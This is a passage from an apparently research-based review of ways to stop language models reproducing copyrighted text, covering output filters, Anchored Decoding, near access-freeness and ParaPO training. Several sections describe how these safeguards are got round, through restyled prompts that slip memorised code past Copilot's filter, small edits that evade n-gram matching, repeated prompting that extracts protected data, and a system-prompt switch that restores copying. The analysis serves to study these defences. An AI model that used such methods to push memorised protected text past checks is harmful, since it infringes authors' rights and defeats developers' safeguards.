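Lightly restyled copies also passed the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that could block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the opening of a famous function in a different format or with a different naming convention. Copilot reproduced the rest of the function in the new style, and the filter didn't recognise it. One version of GPT-3 also reproduced prose in a changed style. It continued 7 of 77 novel openings almost word for word, and when the prompt was all in lower case, it still continued 5 of them, also in lower case.

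These models separated style from content, but they kept the memorised content and changed its surface style, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. A model that is better at restyling text can therefore be better at getting memorised content past a filter that checks only wording.

### BloomScrub: rewriting the match

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes BloomScrub, a filter that works on the finished text. It first removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, so the simplest kinds of restyling don't hide a match. It then looks up every 25-character run in a Bloom filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a chosen length, a second language model receives the list of quotations and rewrites the text without them. BloomScrub repeats this several times if necessary,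 and refuses to answer if a long quotation remains. Because a Bloom filter never misses a stored run, the refusal step guarantees that no quotation from the library above the chosen length reaches the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on news articles, prompting it with the start of each article. Without protection, about 20 per cent of outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. With BloomScrub, at most 0.1 per cent did. Between 6 and 11 per cent still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, and the refusal step reduced this to zero. On New York Times articles, the longest overlap with the real continuation fell from 542 characters to 54 with BloomScrub and 73 with MemFree. Accuracy on factual questions was 47.9 per cent without protection, 47.8 with BloomScrub and 45.0 with MemFree.

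Rewriting the whole text helps because the second model can restructure sentences instead of replacing single words. But none of these tests measured style, so a rewriting model that turned a novelist's sentences into neutral prose would pass all of them, even if the user had asked for the novelist's style. BloomScrub also does nothing about copied characters and plots, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an open problem.

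### Filters in commercial products

GitHub has moved from blocking matches towards showing where they come from. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) acknowledged that blocking did not suit every use and announced a feature to list similar public code. Programmers can now allow matching suggestions and see the repositories and possible licences for any match of 150 characters or more. GitHub's *Code referencing* reports that under 1 per cent of suggestions match public code. The search covers only public code on GitHub, and it doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

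Copilot's newer coding agent, which works on tasks independently, can't block matches. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), it highlights them in its logs even when the user has chosen to block them. Highlighting makes sense for code, because many licences allow copying on certain conditions and a programmer who knows the source can meet them. It would be less useful for a novel, because a link to the source doesn't give the user permission to reproduce a page of it.

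Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code "RECITATION", which Google Cloud defines as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations". Developers have complained that this blocks legitimate work. Martin_Phee described a sudden run of these errors while processing freely available documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, in a post on Google's developer forum titled *RECITATION just started out the blue*. In *finishReason*, another developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash kept stopping while it analysed contracts and court reports that users had uploaded. These complaints don't show how often the filter is wrong, but the problem is hard to avoid, because a summary of a contract may need to quote it, and a match with known text doesn't establish whether the user has the right to quote it.

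### How much exact matching misses

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether its single most likely continuation matches the original exactly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much this test misses by estimating the total probability that a model, given 50 tokens of a passage, produces the next 50 with at most five token edits.

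The probability that a model will produce a near-copy of a passage is impossible to calculate exactly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by two substitutions or fewer. Estimating it by random sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead built continuations one token at a time, kept only the 20 most probable partial versions at each step, and added up the probabilities of the finished versions that were close enough to the original. This total may be too low but never too high, because it leaves out any near-copies that the search dropped. Computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

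The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model. In the bottom row, a passage counts as extractable if its estimated probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

| Test | Exact copies (%) | Up to five edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Estimated probability | 1.42 | 2.57 |

The usual test found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest one found. The gap was also large for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 70B could produce near-copies of 1,606 passages that an exact test would have missed, and for 1,289 of these the probability of an exact copy was zero. The smallest Llama 2 model had 76 such passages, so exact tests miss more as models grow. Typical differences from the original were as small as a space after a dash.

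An older Llama model produced an exact copy of one 50-token passage from *Gatsby* in about 14 per cent of attempts, and an exact or near copy in at least 72 per cent. A filter that rejected only exact copies would therefore let a near copy through in at least 57 per cent of attempts. A developer who tested the filtered output for exact matches would find no copying.

### Choosing a threshold

A filter that blocks shorter runs of matching tokens catches more altered copies. Suppose a model copies 50 tokens but replaces some of them. A single replacement gets the copy past a filter that blocks only 50-token matches. A filter that blocks ten-token matches still catches the copy after four replacements, because the 46 original tokens are split into at most five stretches, and at least one must have ten or more tokens. Five evenly spaced replacements leave no stretch longer than eight tokens,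 so the copy passes the ten-token filter too.

But short runs also match innocent text. Ippolito and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the reference summaries in a collection of US bills contained a ten-token run that was in their filter, often part of the name of a law. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which alone exceeds a 50-character limit. The clock sentences show that the same threshold can both miss copied text and block innocent text.

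| Output | Shares a five-word run with the source | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy ("none of them") | yes | 0.56 |
| Copy altered to pass the filter | no | 0.30 |
| Pastiche about umbrellas | yes | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase | no | 0.00 |

A five-word filter blocks the pastiche, because it contains "and not one of them", but lets the altered copy through. Jaccard similarity correctly scores the altered copy higher than the pastiche, and a threshold of 0.2 would separate them. But it compares whole texts, so one copied paragraph in a long, otherwise original chapter would barely raise the score. Dividing the chapter into short sections solves this, but requires many more comparisons and produces more chance matches. Neither the filter nor Jaccard similarity detects the paraphrase.

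The law doesn't set a threshold either. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite a 1947 American decision that infringement is "not confined to literal and exact repetition", and they consider the near-copies that models can produce to be similar enough to infringe. But even a long exact quotation can be lawful. A sensible compromise is to use short matching runs only to find suspicious passages, then apply a slower comparison or a human check before blocking anything.

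False positives also affect style. If a Bloom filter has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, MemFree wrongly rejects about five proposed tokens on a page of 500. Each rejection replaces the token to which the model gave the highest probability when imitating the author's voice.

### Checking against a named work

Unlike training, a filter can check an output against a particular book. A publisher can supply a novel on the day it comes out, and the developer can add it to the filter's library without changing the model. If the developer later licenses the book, they can remove its text, although a plain Bloom filter would need rebuilding because clearing one book's bits could also erase parts of others. With a separate filter for each book, or an index that records the source of each run of text, the developer can also tell the publisher which book an output matched.

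However, the filter protects only the books in its library. Anchored Decoding needs no such library because it keeps the model close to one that never saw the protected text. Filters also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Even a filter that catches all copied wording may barely reduce other kinds of copying, as the CopyBench results for characters showed.

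## Anchored Decoding: staying close to a model that never saw the protected text

Anchored Decoding compares a model's choices with those of a second model that never saw the protected text. The idea comes from copyright law. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other, so a plaintiff in the United States must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned the access requirement into a condition on a model's output probabilities, which they call near access-freeness.

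### Near access-freeness

The condition compares a model p, whose training data included a protected work C, with a "safe" model that had no access to C. If no output is much more likely under p than under the safe model, p is unlikely to reproduce C, because a model that never saw a long passage has almost no chance of writing it.

In symbols, p is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if for every prompt x and every protected work C,

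Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

where Δ measures how far p's output distribution departs from the safe model's. The strictest choice of Δ is the largest value of log₂[p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)] over all the outputs y that p can produce. With that choice, any set of outputs E satisfies

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x).

If the safe model produces an output substantially similar to C with probability 2^−100 and k is 20 bits, p produces one with probability at most 2^−80.

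The bound only limits p relative to the safe model. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it, so p may too. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. Near access-freeness would not have stopped Gemini 3 Pro from repeating reviewers' sentences, because those sentences were in its prompt.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two parts, with no protected work in both, and train a model on each. At least one of the two models, q₁ and q₂, has then never seen any given work. One of their algorithms combines them as

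p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose q₁ answers a prompt with a memorised page 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise writes the same range of new scenes as q₂. Taking the minimum keeps the new scenes and almost eliminates the page. Z is 0.4, so no output is more than 2.5 times as likely as under either model, and k is about 1.3 bits.

### How Anchored Decoding chooses each token

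Anchored Decoding uses one safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, for all protected works. The other model, called the risky model, is an ordinary large language model that may have memorised copyrighted books. The method requires no further training of the risky model, but it needs both models' next-token probabilities.

The user chooses a budget of k per token. For an output of up to T tokens, the total budget is K = kT. He and colleagues measure it in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). At each step, the software finds the distribution closest to the risky model's among those that stay within the current allowance of the safe model. It measures both distances with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio:

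D(p ‖ p_s) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / p_s(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities,

p*(v) = p_r(v)^w · p_s(v)^(1−w) / Z.

If the risky model is already within the allowance, w is 1 and the software uses that model unchanged. If no allowance is left, w is 0 and the software uses only the safe model for that token. Otherwise, the software searches for the largest w that stays within the allowance.

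Suppose there are two possible next tokens, the first of which continues a memorised passage. The risky model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the safe model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. With equal weights, the geometric means are √(0.99 × 0.10) = 0.315 and √(0.01 × 0.90) = 0.095, which become 0.77 and 0.23 after rescaling. The KL divergence of this distribution from the safe model's is about 1.25 nats. The table shows the effect of other weights.

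| Weight on the risky model | Probability of the memorised token | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.22 |

Two further rules change the allowance from step to step. The first applies a debt to prompts that look memorised. For each token of the prompt, the software calculates the log of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, then averages the five largest positive values. If the risky model assigned each of those five tokens 100 times the probability that the safe model did, the debt is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

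The second rule banks whatever earlier steps did not spend. The allowance at step t, counting from 1, is

k_t = max(0, kt − amount already spent − debt).

With a budget of 1.5 nats per token and a debt of 4.6 nats, the allowance is zero for the first three tokens, so the safe model alone chooses them. At the fourth token, the allowance is 4 × 1.5 − 4.6 = 1.4 nats. Restricting the first tokens makes sense because He and colleagues found that copied runs usually begin early in a continuation. Later, budget left over from tokens where the two models agree can be used on tokens where they differ.

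### What the total budget guarantees

Under these rules, the total divergence from the safe model over the first t tokens never exceeds kt, so the whole output stays within K of that model. But K grows with the length of the output. At k = 1.5 nats per token, which He and colleagues treat as representative, K is 75 nats for 50 tokens and 300 nats for 200.

Whether such a budget prevents copying depends on how improbable the passage is under the safe model. Suppose a memorised passage has 50 tokens and the safe model gives each one a probability of 0.10. The safe model then writes the whole passage with probability 10^−50, a surprisal of about 115 nats.

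He and colleagues prove two versions of the guarantee. The first limits the log ratio for every possible output. With a limit of 75 nats, the passage can be at most e^75, or about 10^33, times as likely as under the safe model, so its probability is at most about 10^−17. The second version, used in their main experiments, limits only the average log ratio. Reciting the passage uses 115 nats, so the model could recite it about two-thirds of the time and still average 75.

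The algorithm does better than this average suggests because it limits how much of the budget each output can use. If the risky model gives every token of the passage a probability of 0.99, an allowance of 1.5 nats reduces each probability to 0.84. The chance of reciting all 50 tokens then falls from 61 per cent to about 1 in 7,000, even without any debt.

Banking weakens the protection later in an output. After 150 tokens on which the models agree, the output could have 225 nats saved, which is more than enough to recite the passage in full, so neither version of the guarantee would rule that out. A fixed allowance with no banking would avoid this, but it gave a worse balance between copying and quality in He and colleagues' tests. With any budget above 2.3 nats per token, the guarantee would give no protection for this passage wherever it appeared.

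### Results on 16 novels

He and colleagues paired three risky models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two safe ones. They trained the smaller safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, so that it would divide text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1. In the other five pairs, the two models divide text differently from each other, so the method works one byte at a time.

They tested copying with passages from CopyBench's 16 novels. Their six metrics were two ROUGE scores, MinHash similarity, the length of the longest shared run in words and in characters, and the total length of shared runs of at least six words. For each metric, they calculated how much of the gap between the risky and safe models a method closed, then averaged the six results. With Llama 3.1 and TinyComma, for example, the longest shared run averaged 58 characters for the risky model and 10 for the safe one. Closing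 75 per cent of that gap would bring the average down to about 22 characters.

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 75 per cent, but a budget of zero would close the whole gap by using only the safe model. He and colleagues chose 75 per cent as the threshold for high protection and compared the quality of each method's output at settings that reached it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 and TinyComma. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency is a language model's rating of the novel continuations from 1 to 5.

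| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model alone (no protection) | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

RCAD steers a model away from a retrieved passage. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from a smaller model. CP-Fuse balances two models, but it was designed for equally capable models trained on separate data, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

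Anchored Decoding almost matched the risky model on factuality and fluency. Across all six pairs, its factuality ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 and its fluency from 4.02 to 4.46. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama 3.1 alone. The byte-level version was about 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte because calculating the debt was slow.

Single examples show the effect of the budget. Prompted with the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, Llama 3.1 continued with 15 words verbatim from the novel. Anchored Decoding produced new text at the tested budgets from 1 to 10 nats per token, but reproduced the same 15 words at 15 nats. The version with a per-byte budget reproduced several sentences of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* at 3 nats per byte.

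The method can also reduce the copying of characters, which filters barely affect. A safe model that has never read a novel is unlikely to guess its characters' names, so each name uses up budget. In a small test with CopyBench's story prompts, Anchored Decoding balanced fluency with avoiding copied characters better than the other methods tested. He and colleagues switched off the debt for this test because it can harm fluency in new stories.

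### Rare styles and rare passages

None of these experiments measured style fidelity. The fluency judge rated grammar, word choice and flow, and was told to ignore any resemblance to a known text, so a well-written page in the wrong voice could score 5.

Anchored Decoding probably loses some style, because the amount of budget a token uses depends only on the two models' probabilities. Suppose the sea novelist's imitator compares a queue leaving a bank to a tide. If the risky model gives "tide" a probability of 0.99 and the safe model gives it 0.10, the word uses 2.22 nats, whether it comes from a memorised page or from the novelist's habit of using tidal images. He and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with facts. As the budget rose, accuracy recovered more slowly in biographies of obscure people, because the safe model contained so little information about them.

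But a style usually leaves a writer more choice than a memorised passage does. If the risky model gives "tide" a probability of 0.40 and the safe model gives it 0.05, following the risky model uses only 0.56 nats of the budget. A memorised passage uses a lot of budget on many tokens in a row. A distinctive image may come only once in a paragraph, so budget left over from earlier tokens can cover it.

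He and colleagues have some evidence that divergence between the two models distinguishes memorised text from ordinary fiction. They measured how far Llama 3.1 diverged from TinyComma on continuations of three kinds of prompt: passages from the novels, requests for biographies, and stories posted on Reddit after Llama's training data ended. Very large divergences were most common for the novels. But the Reddit prompts did not ask for a distinctive author's style, which is the difficult case. A direct test would compare the divergence on new scenes in a novelist's style with the divergence on that novelist's memorised pages, and measure style fidelity at several budgets.

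Vyas and colleagues' original definition of near access-freeness may suit imitation better, because it allows the safe model for one book to be trained on all the novelist's others. TinyComma was trained on none of a living novelist's protected books, so it has had no more exposure to their style than to their text. Under the original definition, a developer could divide the books between the two halves of the training data. Both models could then learn the style, but only one could memorise any given page, and taking the minimum of their probabilities would favour what they share. Neither paper tests this. It would require enough books for both models to learn the style, and both would also learn any detective who appears in every book, so the combined model could still reproduce that character.

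### Copying that the bound still permits

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses the method that takes the minimum of two models' probabilities. Suppose q₁ now outputs the memorised page every time the prompt describes the page's ideas, while q₂ gives that page a probability of 10^−50. The minimum is zero for every other output, so dividing by Z(x) turns 10^−50 into 1, and the combined model always outputs the page. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because its bound for this method varies with the prompt. Here the bound is about 166 bits, which is loose enough to allow the copying. Anchored Decoding avoids this particular failure by fixing the budget in advance.

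A fixed budget still limits each answer separately. Cohen describes a model whose answers look like coin flips but are slightly biased by the training data. With k = 0.1 bits, the coin can land heads 53.6 per cent of the time if a given bit of the data is 1, and 46.4 per cent if it is 0. A user who repeats the prompts often enough can reconstruct the entire dataset. No developer would build such a model, but Anchored Decoding also starts a new budget with every answer. If one attempt has a 1 in 7,000 chance of reciting a passage, 7,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

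Cohen also discusses an experiment by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi, who attacked an image generator protected by a variant of a near access-free algorithm. Repeated attempts raised the attack's success rate from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent with the target picture's original caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent with specially optimised prompts. The published algorithm's proof does not directly apply to the variant because the two differ, but Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of weakness.

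There are also legal objections. Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues, whose argument Cohen quotes and answers, maintain that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". They argue that conditions like near access-freeness are too strict because they also restrict lawful uses, such as borrowing ideas, quoting fairly and copying public-domain works. These conditions are also too lenient when other documents in the training data repeat a work's protected expression, because removing the work itself leaves that expression accessible.

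Cohen accepts both points, but replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. Excessive strictness is a drawback in a method meant to prevent infringement, but excessive leniency defeats the method's purpose. Anchored Decoding can be too lenient as well. He and his colleagues acknowledge that openly licensed blog posts may quote famous passages, and if the safe model has memorised a quotation, repeating it barely departs from what that model would write.

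Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann raise a simpler legal objection, which Cohen also accepts. Someone who copied a book cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same words from somewhere else. So once a model has produced an infringing output, its closeness to a safe model is no defence. The bound is useful in practice because it can make such outputs rare.

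### Clean rooms and differential privacy

Cohen's alternative protects users who would not have copied without the model's help. It borrows from clean-room engineering, in which a team builds a compatible product from a description of the original without seeing the original. Suppose a user works with a model retrained without a certain book or anything derived from it. The user stays within β if, whichever book is left out, the probability that they still produce something substantially similar to protected work that the model has not seen is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every such user has a probability of at most κ of copying with the real model. The definition covers any number of prompts, including prompts based on a book's ideas.

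Cohen shows that differential privacy can achieve this. A differentially private training method adds random noise, so that adding or removing one item of training data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no two items derive from the same protected work. If the dataset draws on N protected works, the risk of copying is at most

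κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, a user who accepts a 10 per cent risk needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen conjectures that careful users can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the bound is barely useful at this scale. Nobody can check a user's β. Cohen thinks a golden dataset is hopeless for pretraining a large model, but that one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning.

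Differential privacy favours patterns that many items share over details that appear in only one, which makes it attractive for learning style. But if each item is a book, one novelist supplies perhaps a dozen, and noise strong enough to hide any one book would probably hide much of the novelist's style too.

### Testing access and similarity separately

A developer could claim either kind of protection without giving outsiders a way to check. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework that replaces such claims with two games between a developer and a copyright owner.

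In the access game, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to include the owner's work in the training data, and the owner tries to tell from the model whether it was included. The owner's score is the rate of correct detections when false accusations are limited to, say, 1 per cent. In the similarity game, the owner starts with partial information, such as a picture's caption, and tries to reconstruct the work using the model. The developer states a maximum success rate for each game, and anyone who exceeds it refutes the claim.

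Saha and colleagues prove that, for any fixed budget above zero, there is a k-NAF model on which attacks succeed in both games almost every time. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics abstracts and creative writing, and Stable Diffusion on two sets of pictures. They tested an algorithm from Vyas and colleagues that rejects outputs too far from the safe models. It barely reduced the attacks' success in either game, even with stricter thresholds. Differential privacy reduced it substantially. In creative writing, the fluency score was 3.86 without protection, 3.87 with weak privacy (ε = 50) and 3.58 with stronger privacy (ε = 5).

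This contrast comes partly from different aims. Vyas and colleagues wanted to control outputs, and state that a model could store its whole training set and still satisfy their definition. Saha and colleagues treat the trained model itself as a possible copy. They did not test Anchored Decoding, but it leaves the risky model's weights unchanged, as a filter does.

A developer who wants imitation without copying can lose the access game and still succeed. The model's output may show that it was trained on a novel because it has learned the novelist's style, even if it cannot reproduce a page. The similarity game fits the developer's goal better, but it needs a distance measure that ignores shared style. Otherwise, a good pastiche could count as a successful reconstruction.

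## ParaPO: training a model to prefer a paraphrase to a memorised passage

Filters and Anchored Decoding restrain a model that would otherwise recite memorised pages. Further training could instead change what the model tends to write. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ParaPO* (Paraphrase Preference Optimization). They paired thousands of passages that a model had memorised with paraphrases, and trained the model to prefer the paraphrases. Tong Chen had also led the work on CopyBench, where telling a model not to copy had little effect.

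### Finding and rewriting memorised text

Chen and colleagues sampled a million documents at random from Pile-CC, a large collection of web pages. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each document and used ROUGE-L to compare the 32 tokens it generated next with the real ones. They kept the 16,000 highest-scoring segments, each 96 tokens long. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then paraphrased each one, with instructions to preserve its meaning and, as far as possible, its length.

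This procedure selects the passages the model reproduces most accurately, which need not be literature. The paper's examples are a user's question about a software fix and a job advertisement for a medical centre in Nashville. The paraphrase of the advertisement changes "teaching, discovery and patient care" to "education, innovation, and healthcare".

### The loss

The training uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimisation. For a memorised segment *x* and its paraphrase *y*, the loss is

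L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − ln(π(x)/π₀(x))]).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Chen and colleagues set the scaling factor β to 0.1.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the memorised segment by 20 nats and raises that of the paraphrase by 5. The bracket is now 25, and multiplying by β gives 2.5. Since σ(2.5) is 0.92, the loss falls to about 0.08. The pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ, so it falls to about 15 per cent of its initial value.

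A drop of 20 nats makes the whole segment about 500 million times less likely. But if the drop is spread evenly over 96 tokens, each token's probability falls by only 19 per cent. A token that started at 0.99 would still have a probability of 0.80, and a model that always chose the most likely token would still recite the segment. To prevent this, training has to lower the probability of some tokens much more than others, so that the model departs from the passage at those points.

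The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. Lowering the log-probability of the memorised segment by 30 nats and that of the paraphrase by 5 gives the same loss of 0.08, even though the model is now less likely to produce either. This is one way preference training can damage a model's other abilities.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The table compares ParaPO with other kinds of training. The web and book columns give the percentage of passages for which the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. The creative writing column gives the percentage of 11-word runs in new stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. For the last column, Chen and colleagues named a public-domain book or poem and its author, asked the model for the text, and counted how often it got the opening right. Lower is better in every column except the last.

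| Training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning books (gradient ascent) | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Unlearning books (NPO) | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

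ParaPO's training data contained none of the test passages, so what the model learned from web pages carried over to books. Ordinary training on the same paraphrases had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the model needs the memorised version as a negative example.

The two unlearning methods almost eliminated copying from the test's book collection, which is unsurprising because that collection was their forget set. They slightly reduced copying from web pages and had almost no effect on creative writing. Unlearning is therefore a poor way to reduce copying in general, but it is meant for removing specific text. A publisher who wants one book removed can name it as the forget set, whereas ParaPO has no way to target a particular book.

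In creative writing, ParaPO reduced the overlap most in speeches, from 22.3 to 13.7 per cent, and hardly at all in poems, from 12.4 to 11.9 per cent. Shorter matches barely changed. In stories, the share of five-word runs that occurred in the Pile fell from 99.0 to 98.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model still starts reproducing a memorised passage and departs from it once it has produced a long run. That would fit the calculation above, in which training has to concentrate its effect on a few tokens.

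The model also became somewhat less capable. Its score fell from 64.0 to 61.2 on a test of knowledge, from 58.0 to 53.5 on mathematics and from 63.3 to 59.8 on reasoning. Because of losses like these, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, raises the question of how much memorisation a useful model requires. But on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ParaPO reduced overlap in creative writing from 15.1 to 10.2 per cent, and the mathematics score rose from 83.5 to 86.5.

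### Familiar text and protected text

The random-segment control used the same loss and the same kind of paraphrases as ParaPO, but its segments were chosen at random from Pile-CC rather than for being memorised. For books, it achieved only 3 points of ParaPO's 14-point reduction, so most of that effect depended on using memorised text. For web pages, it achieved 9 of the 11.8 points, so much of the improvement there seems to come from something else, perhaps a general preference for Llama 3.1 70B's phrasing over that of web pages.

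Chen and colleagues speculate that the model has difficulty distinguishing a passage from its paraphrase unless it has memorised one of them. When it has, the memorised version is much more probable, and training can use this difference. They tested the idea on 10,000 web documents they had not used for training. The probability of most documents barely changed, but many of those that were most predictable to the original model became noticeably less likely.

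*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) provides independent evidence that networks contain such a signal, using a technique that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer. In the later layers, memorised tokens often had a probability more than 0.5 higher than other tokens, and they became highly predictable well before the final layer.

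If this explanation is right, the model has learned to avoid very familiar text, whoever owns it. The loss of quotations supports this reading. Recall of famous openings fell by 94 per cent, from 26.5 to 1.5, close to the 90 per cent reduction in copying from books. Those openings all came from public-domain works, so suppressing them brought no legal benefit. Nothing in this training teaches the model to treat a living novelist's page differently from the Gettysburg Address. The training may even suppress the novelist's page less, because a page that the model has only partly memorised is less familiar than a famous speech.

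### A switch for copying

Chen and colleagues tried to restore the model's ability to quote by making copying depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They labelled each training pair "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" at random. They kept the paraphrase as the preferred text in the "No" pairs and reversed the "Yes" pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the memorised segment when the label was "Yes". In one version, half of the training data were ordinary preference pairs, which developers use to make a model more helpful.

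They tested this on Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions. The table includes two measures of that ability. IFEval checks whether answers satisfy explicit requirements, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web | Creative writing | Quotations recalled | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
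|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Switch, set to "No" | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| Switch, set to "Yes" | 14.4 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| Switch and ordinary pairs, "No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| Switch and ordinary pairs, "Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

The version with ordinary pairs kept nearly all its quotations when set to "Yes", and copied much less from web pages when set to "No". Telling the unmodified Tulu to be original reduced copying from web pages only to 16.0 and overlap in creative writing only to 8.4. But because one setting applies to the whole conversation, the switch can't provide both originality and accurate quotation in the same output, which a user would need for a new story in which a character recites Lincoln.

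The "No" setting also made the model worse at following instructions. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 32.8 to 23.9 with ordinary pairs in the mixture, and to 5.2 without them.

The switch is also direct evidence that ParaPO leaves the memorised text in the weights. In the model trained without ordinary pairs, changing "No" to "Yes" in the system prompt raised copying from web pages from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent. Anyone who can edit that prompt can bring much of the text back. Chen and colleagues accept this, and describe the method as controlling when the model uses its memory.

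In Tulu, ordinary instruction tuning without any paraphrase pairs had already reduced copying from books to 1.2 per cent, from about 16, and ParaPO without a switch reduced it to zero. So in a model that people would use as an assistant, ParaPO has less copying from books left to remove. However, Tulu recalled slightly more quotations than the original Llama. A model that rarely continues a passage from a book may still recite one when a user asks for it by name, so the book test alone can make a model look safer than it is.

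### What the paraphrases do to style

None of these tests asked for a particular author's style or measured whether an output had it. The training pairs give some reason to worry that ParaPO weakens style imitation. Suppose the model has memorised the sentence about the widow Harl's nine clocks. The earlier paraphrase, about her "nine timepieces", loses the dry humour as well as the wording. A model could learn to prefer it by avoiding either the original words or the original manner, and both would lower the loss. Since Llama 3.1 70B wrote all 16,000 preferred versions, the training may also make imitations of any author sound more like Llama.

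Pairs meant to train imitation would use the same style in both texts. For example, the memorised sentence about the clocks could be the rejected text and the pastiche about the ferryman's umbrellas the preferred one. The model would then gain nothing by giving up the style. It might learn to avoid clocks and widows instead, so the training would also need pairs that keep the subject and style but change the wording. Such rewrites are hard to produce, and readers or a style embedding would have to check them.

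ParaPO has little effect on copied characters and plots, as one would expect, because every preferred paraphrase in its training data repeats the content of the original. Chen and colleagues tested Tulu on CopyBench before and after ParaPO training, using slightly lower thresholds than the benchmark's own. The closest match to a novel's wording fell from a perfect ROUGE-L score of 1.00 to 0.46. The number of stories with more than four copied events fell from 36 (2.0 per cent) to 22 (1.2 per cent), while the number with more than two copied characters rose from 104 (5.9 per cent) to 113 (6.4 per cent).

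### Other choices of preferred text

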